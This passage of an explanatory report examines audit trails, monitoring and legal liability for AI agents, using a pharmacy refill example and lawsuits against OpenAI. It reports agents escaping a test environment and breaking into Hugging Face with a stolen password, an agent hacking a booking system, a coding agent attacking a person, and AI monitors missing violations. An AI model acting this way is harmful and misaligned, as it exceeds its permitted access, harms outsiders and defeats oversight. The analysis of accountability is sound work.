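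Redaction is most useful when a log leaves the company. Inside the pharmacy, limits on access can protect much of patients' privacy. An engineer fixing the refill agent could see its tool calls and when they happened, while only someone investigating a patient's complaint could open that patient's entries. Jenkins and colleagues suggest judging such arrangements by whether patients, regulators and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

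Deleting logs on a schedule reduces the damage from a leak, but it can also destroy evidence before anyone complains. If the pharmacy kept its logs for six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, a patient who discovered the mistake after eight months would find them gone. Jenkins and colleagues recommend different rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. The pharmacy could, for example, delete ordinary chat after a few weeks, keep orders for years, and stop deleting the records of any patient who complains.

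The pharmacy could also log hashes in place of the sensitive text and keep the prescription itself in a separate encrypted store with its own deletion date. After the pharmacy deletes the prescription, the hash chain still passes its checks because it never contained the text. If the clinic has kept a copy, it can prove the copy is genuine by hashing it and comparing the result with the logged hash. If nobody has a copy, the hash won't reveal what the prescription said.

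Short entries need extra protection because a snooper who knows the tablets come in four strengths can hash all four and see which one matches. The pharmacy can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, as long as it keeps that number secret and deletes it along with the prescription. The clinic would then need its own copy of the number to prove a match.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another method, which encrypts the entries and later destroys the key. Software calculates each entry's key from a master key covering a period of time. Deleting an entry's key is not enough, because anyone with the master key can recalculate it. The paper does not guarantee that destroying the master key would count as erasure under the GDPR. That depends partly on whether someone could still link the remaining details to a person.

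### Too many records to read

According to Observer's piece, one person can read everything that five agents produce but only a sample of what 30 produce, and at 300 nobody reads it all. These numbers are illustrative, but *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that one agent can generate dozens of records within seconds and that a company may run hundreds of agents at once.

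Sampling works well for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the pharmacy's agents handle 10,000 refills a week and a pharmacist checks 100 at random. If a fault spoils one refill in 20, the chance that the pharmacist sees at least one bad refill is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If only five of the 10,000 refills are wrong, the chance is about 1 − 0.99^5, or 5%. Most weeks, the pharmacist would find nothing and might conclude that the agents made no errors.

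Automated review can cover every record. *Efficient Auditing* uses inexpensive fixed rules to select which records a more expensive AI auditor reads. Some rules look for suspicious sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending data out. Another AI model writes the rules and revises them after seeing which harmful runs they missed and which harmless ones they flagged. The rules could still miss a kind of harm that was absent from those examples. In the pharmacy's case, one rule comparing the strength ordered with the strength prescribed would have been enough to catch the mistake immediately.

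AI auditors are less reliable where judgement is needed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in a simulated setting, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed the actions of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the agent's full reasoning.

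OpenAI has not disclosed how many records the comparison included or why the reviewer did worse, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable. In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which is a good reason to use an auditor from a different developer. For its own tests, AISI combines an AI monitor with manual review.

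Review after an incident takes far less effort because the investigator knows from the complaint where to look. It can also go much deeper, as METR's six-day review of OpenAI's records did. But somebody has to notice the harm first. Harm that puts someone in hospital will probably prompt an investigation, while a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected may never suspect anything.

The pharmacy would do best to run fixed rules on every order and keep the full log for complaints. It could use the pharmacist's 100 weekly checks on orders that the rules had passed, because otherwise it would know little about what the rules were missing.

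### Someone to answer for the agent

Even after all this work, the finding may be only that the pharmacy's refill agent broke the pharmacy's rule. Observer's piece calls for each system to have a named person with the power to shut it down. That person would resemble a manager, who answers for a team without reading every email. According to the piece, such people would oversee more systems than they could watch directly.

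A named owner gives the patient someone to ask and staff someone to warn. At OpenAI, such an owner might have brought the May and June warning signs to the leaders who handled the July outage. But the proposal works only within a company, because the clinic and the pharmacy would each have a named owner, and the two could blame each other as their employers did.

A more serious objection is that the company may be appointing a scapegoat. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a responsible person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Agents make all of these harder to provide. The person may see only the final result, another company may control the logs, and the agent may act before anyone can review its work.

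The refill agent ordered the wrong tablets a minute after the prescription arrived, and they were in the post 17 minutes later. The named pharmacist might have first heard about the error from the hospital. If the vendor had switched the agent to a new model the night before, the pharmacist might not have known about that either. The comparison with a manager is also imperfect, because a manager can usually learn something by asking an employee what went wrong. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that asking an agent is much less useful.

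The objection is strong against a company that only adds a name to a form. It is weaker if the owner can actually stop the agent without first proving that something is wrong, and if the company limits how many agents one person oversees. The audit trail can also help protect the owner if it records what they could see and when they could have stepped in. If the pharmacist had asked for a rule blocking any change of strength, and a manager had refused because it would slow down refills, the log should contain the request and the manager's name.

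## Who is legally responsible today when an agent causes harm?

The patient who took a double dose wants compensation as well as an explanation. An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so nobody can sue it, fine it or collect a debt from it. Courts look for the person or company behind it. According to Keith's *Panel* (2026), Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a congressional panel in October 2026 that lawyers were coming for "your company" rather than the model.

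Lawyers broadly agree on that much, but it is less clear which company has to pay and what the injured person has to prove. The United States has no federal law specifically on harm caused by AI agents, although bills are pending in Congress. Claimants therefore rely on older laws about contracts, carelessness, defective products and hacking.

### Why the law treats software as a tool

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, as an estate agent does for a seller. A computer program cannot agree to anything, so the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

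Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, argues that an AI agent's legal status as a tool counts against the company using it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", meaning the employee had abandoned the job to do something else, but a company cannot use this defense for a tool.

But the same rule can help companies. If a human pharmacist misreads 5 mg as 10 mg, the pharmacy is liable for its employee's carelessness, even if it trained and supervised that person well. A tool can't be careless, so if an agent makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that the pharmacy itself, or someone working there, failed to take reasonable care. Replacing an employee with an agent may therefore leave the patient with more to prove.

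The best-known attempt to blame the software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy actually required passengers to request the discount before flying. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

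This was a full decision, unlike the American rulings so far, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot had also only given bad advice. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same conclusion. That seems likely because Air Canada would have been responsible for the same mistake on an ordinary web page.

### Contracts that an agent makes

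Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs when the company wanted 500. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form binding contracts even if no human reviewed the deal. The seller must show there was an agreement, and the agent's order is usually enough.

The law is less clear when the agent makes an obvious mistake. The Act lets a person undo a slip made while dealing with another party's program if the program offered no chance to correct it. It has no matching rule for mistakes made by a program, so the buyer would have to rely on the general law of mistake. A court might release the buyer if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order for 5,000 chairs was a mistake.

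Contract law mostly helps people who had a contract. When a coding agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had no contract with whoever was running it.

### Negligence

A third party harmed by an agent will usually consider negligence first, because it requires no contract and allows claims against the developer, the vendor or the deployer. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

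Reasonable precautions are hard to define for agents. Judges have long experience deciding what a careful driver would do, but companies have used agents for only a few years and vary widely in how they monitor them. The pharmacy would probably lose under any standard, because a single rule comparing two tablet strengths would have stopped the order. If the error had come from an unusual interaction between a patient's file and a new model, each side would bring experts to argue about what checks a careful pharmacy would have made.

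A claimant generally also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that the defendant could have foreseen this type of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. For example, a company that lets an agent delete files can foresee that it might delete the wrong ones. Developers' own warnings may help claimants show this. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

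Proving causation depends heavily on records. OpenAI's replay of its agents' activity, for example, would help a claimant argue that better monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

US courts generally don't compensate strangers for purely financial loss in negligence, so even a claimant who can prove carelessness may recover nothing for it. This rule wouldn't affect the patient, who was physically injured, but it could defeat a claim by a shop that lost a day's sales because someone else's agent overloaded a service the shop relied on.

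The panel that Keith reports on also raised two complicating cases, one where a user deliberately tells an agent to do something wrong and one where several parties modify an open model before it causes harm. In either case, the original developer can argue that someone else's conduct was the real cause.

### Claims against the company that made the agent

Product liability depends more on what a company sold than on how carefully it behaved. The claimant must show that the defendant supplied a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A bystander who never bought the product can sue. Liability is strict in principle, but for design defects, courts in many US states consider whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which brings back much of the argument about carelessness.

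American courts developed product liability rules for physical goods and have not settled whether they cover software. The main case in favour of covering it is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go forward, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

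The company had asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

OpenAI still disputes that such software is a product. In October 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked the court again in late November to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

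The line between design and expression should cause less trouble with agents, since deleting a database expresses no idea, but the defect may be harder to identify. If an agent that refills prescriptions fills 9,995 of 10,000 orders correctly, its maker will say that it works better than most pharmacists. The claimant's best response is probably to propose a specific safer design, such as software that prevents the agent from changing a dose without a person's approval.

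In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, the software vendor, could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. "Agent" here refers to the company, and its software is still treated as a tool.

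The court later allowed the age-discrimination claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if the theory succeeds, vendors of agents that screen applicants could face discrimination claims along with the employers who use those agents.

### Hacking without a hacker

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but laws against hacking don't fit the case well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim who lost at least $5,000 can sue under it. Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's equivalent, applies to someone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission.

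If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the agent is the criminal's tool and the intent is obvious. But an agent with a legitimate task may use a stolen password because that is the quickest way to finish, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the break-in or knew about it. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unethical, but a court that treats software as a tool cannot easily treat its reasoning as a person's guilty mind.

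A claimant can instead look for that knowledge among the staff, some of whom noticed the agents' suspicious network activity in June and let the test continue. This is useful evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face, because staff could have known that the agents were getting out of the test environment without knowing where they were going. Some criminal statutes require only recklessness, and a claimant would have a much better chance under one of those.

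### What AB 316 removes

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The defendant may still dispute that its AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the patient sued in California, the pharmacy could not defend itself by saying that the refill agent had acted on its own. But it could argue that the vendor had installed a faulty update the night before, or that the clinic's agent had sent a confusing message, and ask the court to assign part of the blame to the vendor or the clinic.

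The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the original version of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments to the bill on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had already noted that no defendant was known to have won by blaming the AI's autonomy, and that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case.

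The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 saves claimants from fighting an argument that courts would probably have rejected anyway. It probably does not help them prove intent, because a company that says it didn't know about a break-in is denying something the claimant has to prove rather than blaming the AI.

### The suits against OpenAI

Three lawsuits now test some of these laws against a developer whose agents attacked outsiders. Florida's lawsuit was originally about ChatGPT and later expanded to include the agents.

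| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Legal claims | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | Suit on 1 June; request for a temporary injunction on 28 September | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Among other things, no new models without independent safeguards and approval |
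| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | Unfair competition, based on California's hacking law | A ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, and legal fees |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, return of money and profits |

LASST was not a victim of the breach. Hugging Face indicated it would not sue, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, then decided it was important for somebody to bring a case (California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026)). Lawsuits are an unreliable way to hold companies to account if the business that was harmed has reasons not to sue.

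The agents did not hack LASST, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge unlawful business practices if it has suffered a loss of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. This is a plausible basis for the suit because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, that diverted staff time can count as a loss under this law.

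LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI could reply that the statute concerns AI that harmed the plaintiff, whereas its agents harmed Hugging Face. Even if LASST wins on both points, it has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the university shooting. In its request for an injunction, the state also cited the Hugging Face breach and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics site. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court.

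Even if the judge agrees with Florida, the state may win less than it asked for. The state law behind the request allows an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* expresses doubt that an order would have force elsewhere. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida filed the motion.

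Unlike LASST, which must show its own loss, California's attorney general can sue without showing that the state lost anything, and has added a claim about broken safety promises. The most ambitious part of the case is the public nuisance claim, which treats OpenAI's testing practices as a danger to the whole community, like a factory's pollution of a river. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

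The penalties could be small by OpenAI's standards. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If the court counted each of the 80 known loss-of-control incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and orders to hand over profits or change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

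No court had ruled on OpenAI's liability in any of these suits by mid-November 2026. The suits may clarify the duties of developers that test dangerous models, but a business would learn little from them about its own liability when an agent it bought emails the wrong person.

### Contracts that pass the blame to the customer

Vendors and developers try to settle legal responsibility in advance through their contracts. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest developers of agents, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If courts enforce such a clause, the customer cannot easily recover from the provider its own losses or what it has had to pay others.

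The clause does not bind the patient, because a contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The patient can still sue the pharmacy, the vendor and the developer. If a court orders the vendor to pay the patient, the vendor may use the contract to demand reimbursement from the pharmacy.

Such terms can still hurt outsiders indirectly. If the pharmacy is small and uninsured, the patient may win a judgment that the pharmacy cannot pay. The patient could still sue the vendor, but would need a separate claim, such as that the agent was defective.

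Contract terms matter most when the customer is the victim. PocketOS had chosen to use the coding agent that deleted its database, so its claim for compensation would depend largely on the terms it had agreed to with the companies whose services it used.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new directive, according to the law firm Jones Day. This could happen quickly with agents because vendors change them often.

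The liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release.

According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer's care is not a defence under the directive, whereas under AB 316 a careful company can still win a negligence case by showing that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did.

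A manufacturer used to have a defence if the defect appeared only after it had released the product. The directive removes this defence for defects that come from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates and a failure to provide security updates. If the vendor moved the pharmacy's agent to a new model, the vendor would be liable for the harm that the new model's defects caused.

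The company that trained the model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This largely solves the "many hands" problem for the injured person. However, a deployer that only uses a product is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product, so the patient would have to sue the pharmacy under national negligence law.

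### Getting the evidence

The patient probably can't explain how the agent went wrong, but *Article 9* of the directive lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A prescription for 5 mg, a box of 10 mg tablets and a hospital record should be enough to make the case plausible. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to protect trade secrets.

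*Article 10* adds rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the court accepts unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

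If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For especially complex products, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows to be likely, if proving it would still be excessively difficult even after disclosure.

The pharmacy's agent doubled a dose during a routine refill. This looks like an obvious malfunction, and an overdose is its typical result. The vendor could still rebut the presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the pharmacy had switched off the check on tablet strength.

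The directive's notes also list a product without legally required logging as an example of one that breaks mandatory safety rules. A vendor that ignored the AI Act's logging duties could then have to prove that its agent was not defective. This won't matter much at first, because those duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

The two laws also set mismatched time limits. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the harm and who was responsible, and generally no more than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. But the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. *Article 9* covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so a vendor that deleted its logs on schedule might not trigger the presumption for failing to disclose. In that case, the patient would have to rely on one of the other presumptions.

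### Who can claim in Europe, and for what

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It leaves out property and data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, and a breach of privacy or discrimination does not count as damage by itself. These limits rule out many of the harms that agents commonly cause:

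| Harm, if it happened in the EU | Would the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes a double dose and goes to hospital | Yes | Physical injury |
| An agent on a home computer deletes a family's photographs | Yes | Loss of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No | The claimant is a company |
| An agent emails a customer's private details to a stranger | No | Breach of privacy alone |
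| An agent unfairly rejects a job applicant | No | Discrimination and lost income alone |
| A chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund rules | No | Purely financial loss |

Some of these people have other remedies. The customer, for example, could claim compensation under the GDPR, and the applicant could use equality law. But they could not rely on the directive's presumptions, and each would have to meet the requirements of a different law.

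In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers and claims for harms that the product rules leave out. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's law.

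### Whether national laws will be ready

Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive, also by 9 December 2026. In June 2026, Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted its law. Ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, had published drafts. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the old national law and ask the court to interpret it, as far as possible, in line with the new rules.

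The drafts also differ, even though the directive is supposed to produce nearly identical rules everywhere. The directive does not define terms such as "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty". Sweden's draft requires a claimant to seek disclosure before relying on the presumption for difficult cases, while Finland's does not, although seeking disclosure may strengthen the case.

Countries may also choose whether to let manufacturers argue that science was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when the product was under their control. Germany and Sweden plan to keep this defence, and Finland plans not to allow it. For agents, the choice could determine whether a developer is liable when its model does something that no known test could have revealed. The defence should not help developers with familiar failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

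### Britain

In the UK, strict liability for defective products covers goods and electricity, but it may not cover software supplied separately from a physical product; the law is unclear. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027. Legal 500 expects the final report in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

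British companies that sell agents in the EU will not have long to prepare for strict liability. A British vendor of a prescription-refill agent could soon be strictly liable to an injured patient in Hungary, while a patient in Leeds with the same injury might have to prove that someone was careless.

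## Which liability rules would make agents safer, and what would they miss?

The Trump administration hopes that the threat of lawsuits will keep AI companies careful without new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Liability makes companies more careful, an effect economists call *deterrence*, only to the extent that they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Companies that run agents may expect to pay for little of it.

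### When a precaution is worth buying

Suppose a firm runs an agent that causes outsiders an average of $800,000 in losses a year. Having an employee approve the agent's riskiest actions would cost the firm $300,000 a year and prevent $600,000 of those losses, so the firm and the outsiders together would be $300,000 a year better off.

If the firm has to pay for all the harm, it adds the approval step, because its yearly cost falls from $800,000 to $500,000 ($300,000 for the step and $200,000 for the harm that still happens). But if victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the firm, the step saves it just $150,000 a year in compensation, which is less than the $300,000 the step costs, so the firm doesn't add it.

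| Share of the harm that victims can trace to the firm | Firm's yearly cost without the step | Firm's yearly cost with the step |
|---|---|---|
| All | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| Half | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| A quarter | $200,000 | $350,000 |

The firm breaks even when victims can trace half the harm, because the step costs half as much as the harm it prevents. If the step cost $30,000, the firm would buy it even if victims could trace only a tenth of the harm. Poor records therefore weaken the incentive most for expensive precautions, such as paying people to review an agent's work.

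Even perfect logs would not change the firm's decision if it owed outsiders nothing, and a duty to pay has little effect if nobody can show whose agent did the damage. The firm also saves money when records are bad. Its cheapest option costs $500,000 a year when victims can trace all the damage, but $200,000 when they can trace only a quarter. A firm that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to log less unless the law makes that expensive, for instance by presuming that a firm without logs caused the harm.

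Courts could raise damages instead. If victims trace only a quarter of the harm to the firm, making it pay four times the loss in each traced case brings its total back to the full $800,000. *Punitive Damages* (1998), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, sets out this formula. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm by agents goes untraced, and a firm whose excellent logs let victims trace all the harm would pay four times the total loss.

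### Negligence or strict liability?

The table assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm that victims trace to it. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. A court would probably call it careless to go without the approval step, which prevents twice as much harm as it costs. The firm would then owe compensation for the $600,000 of harm that the step would have prevented, but not for the other $200,000. With the step, it would owe nothing. The step saves the firm $600,000 in compensation under either rule, so both rules lead to the same amount of care, at least if courts make no mistakes.

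Strict liability does more than negligence to discourage a firm from using its agent too often. Suppose the least useful tenth of the agent's tasks earns the firm $10,000 a year and causes $20,000 in harm, a tenth of the harm that remains even when the firm is careful. The firm would drop those tasks under strict liability but keep them under negligence, where a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm it causes. Shavell made this argument about risky activities in general in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It applies with some force to agents because a firm can go from 100 copies to 10,000 without hiring anyone, and courts rarely ask whether a careful firm would have run fewer.

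Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, draws the opposite conclusion for foundation models, the general-purpose models inside most agents. He prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity gives outsiders. If those same tasks were also worth $15,000 to people who pay the firm nothing, they would do more good than harm, but strict liability would still end them. This argument works well for a model that thousands of researchers use for free, but it's weaker for a refill agent, whose benefits go mostly to pharmacies and patients who pay for them.

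Negligence also gives the victim more to prove. If victims can trace every loss but can prove carelessness in only half the cases, the approval step saves the firm $300,000, and the firm only just breaks even on it despite perfect records. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, considers this burden impossible for victims when design and safety decisions are made out of public view in a few laboratories. The law professor Ryan Calo is less pessimistic, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He accepts that proof is harder while norms for safe AI are still emerging, but expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. He also thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

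Liability rules also differ in how much they encourage new precautions, which may matter more than volume for a young technology. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that under current law a developer pays only if it failed to adopt well-established precautions. A company that already does what its competitors do has no legal reason to invent anything better. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to look for new precautions.

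Strict liability should not cover every loss, though. If an agent buys shares for a customer and the market falls, the customer has lost money but the agent has done nothing wrong. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes holding firms liable without fault only where someone can reduce the remaining risk and someone can insure it. He argues that market losses fail this test because the firm would be guaranteeing results it cannot control. He would still apply strict liability when a financial agent carries out an instruction wrongly. By analogy, a firm would be liable without proof of fault if its agent ordered 5,000 chairs instead of 500.

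In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a more modest reform, that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. Taken literally, this would make the pharmacy answer for the doubled dose as it would for an employee's mistake. However, when they discuss chatbots that defame people, they apply the usual negligence test of whether the designer took reasonable care. They would also replace tests of intent with tests of reasonable conduct, which would make hacking laws much easier to apply to agents. And they want the law to consider a company's decision to use AI at all, which would let a court in a negligence case take some account of how much the company uses it.

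### Developer, vendor or deployer?

Most losses involve several companies, and precautions are taken only if the right company has a reason to take them. Kolt (2026) argues that the company that can prevent the harm and has the resources to put it right should pay. Kolt would judge this by who has the safety test results, who can change the agent's design or operation, and who has the money.

Kolt also warns against copying the ordinary law of agency, where a person's liability depends on how much control they have over whoever acts for them. Applied to AI, that rule would reward a company for giving up control of its agents.

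The company that can prevent harm most cheaply varies with the mistake:

| Mistake | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| A refill agent doubles a dose | Vendor | Build one check on tablet strength for every pharmacy |
| An agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | Deployer | Restrict which records the agent can open and whom it can write to |
| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company | Developer | Seal the test environment and watch the agent |
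| A user asks for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent hacks the booking system | Developer or vendor | Stop the agent from getting round access controls |

Axios describes an allegation from Australia that an agent used a hack to take another person's place in a fitness class. The user had apparently asked only for a place, and few people would expect that request to lead to a hack. A rule that always blamed the user or the deployer would give the wrong party a reason to be careful in a case like this. A rule that always blamed the developer would do the same when a company lets an agent read every customer's file and email anyone, because the developer can't do much about that.

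Splitting losses equally weakens each party's incentive to prevent them. If the developer, vendor and deployer in the first example each paid a third of the losses, the approval step would save the deployer only $200,000, even with perfect records, so the deployer would decline to spend $300,000 on it. The other two would save $400,000 between them and could offer to share the cost, but they would have to know about the risk and negotiate with every customer.

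A better arrangement lets the victim collect from any of the companies and then divides the cost among them according to what each did wrong. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill does roughly this, and it also voids contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Voiding them would protect a small vendor that cannot test or repair the model it buys, but it might also prevent a sensible deal in which a large customer takes on a risk it can control better. Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed by Axios, would hold the leading laboratories primarily responsible in many cases and assign a share to companies whose hosting or deployment choices contributed to the harm.

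### Harm too large to pay for

Suppose a firm worth $500 million runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is one ten-thousandth of $500 million, or $50,000 a year. It would turn down a safeguard that removed the danger for $100,000 a year.

Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Stricter rules don't solve it. The Future of Life Institute's other model bill would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so victims would not have to prove negligence, but a bankrupt company would be no more able to pay them. The largest developers could pay $10 billion, but probably not the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and many vendors could not pay even a small fraction of that.

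In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for collecting some of the money earlier, through extra damages when an agent causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, the firm's expected loss is $950,000 less than the expected harm. Suppose the same danger also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a minor incident. If the court added $9.5 million to the damages for that incident, the firm's expected loss would rise by $950,000, to the full $1 million, and it would buy the safeguard.

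Weil's proposal would give courts a reason to take near misses seriously, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm. If the minor incident did $500,000 of damage, Weil's award would be 19 times that. Finally, the proposal depends on a warning incident, and some catastrophes might happen without one.

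### Making firms insure

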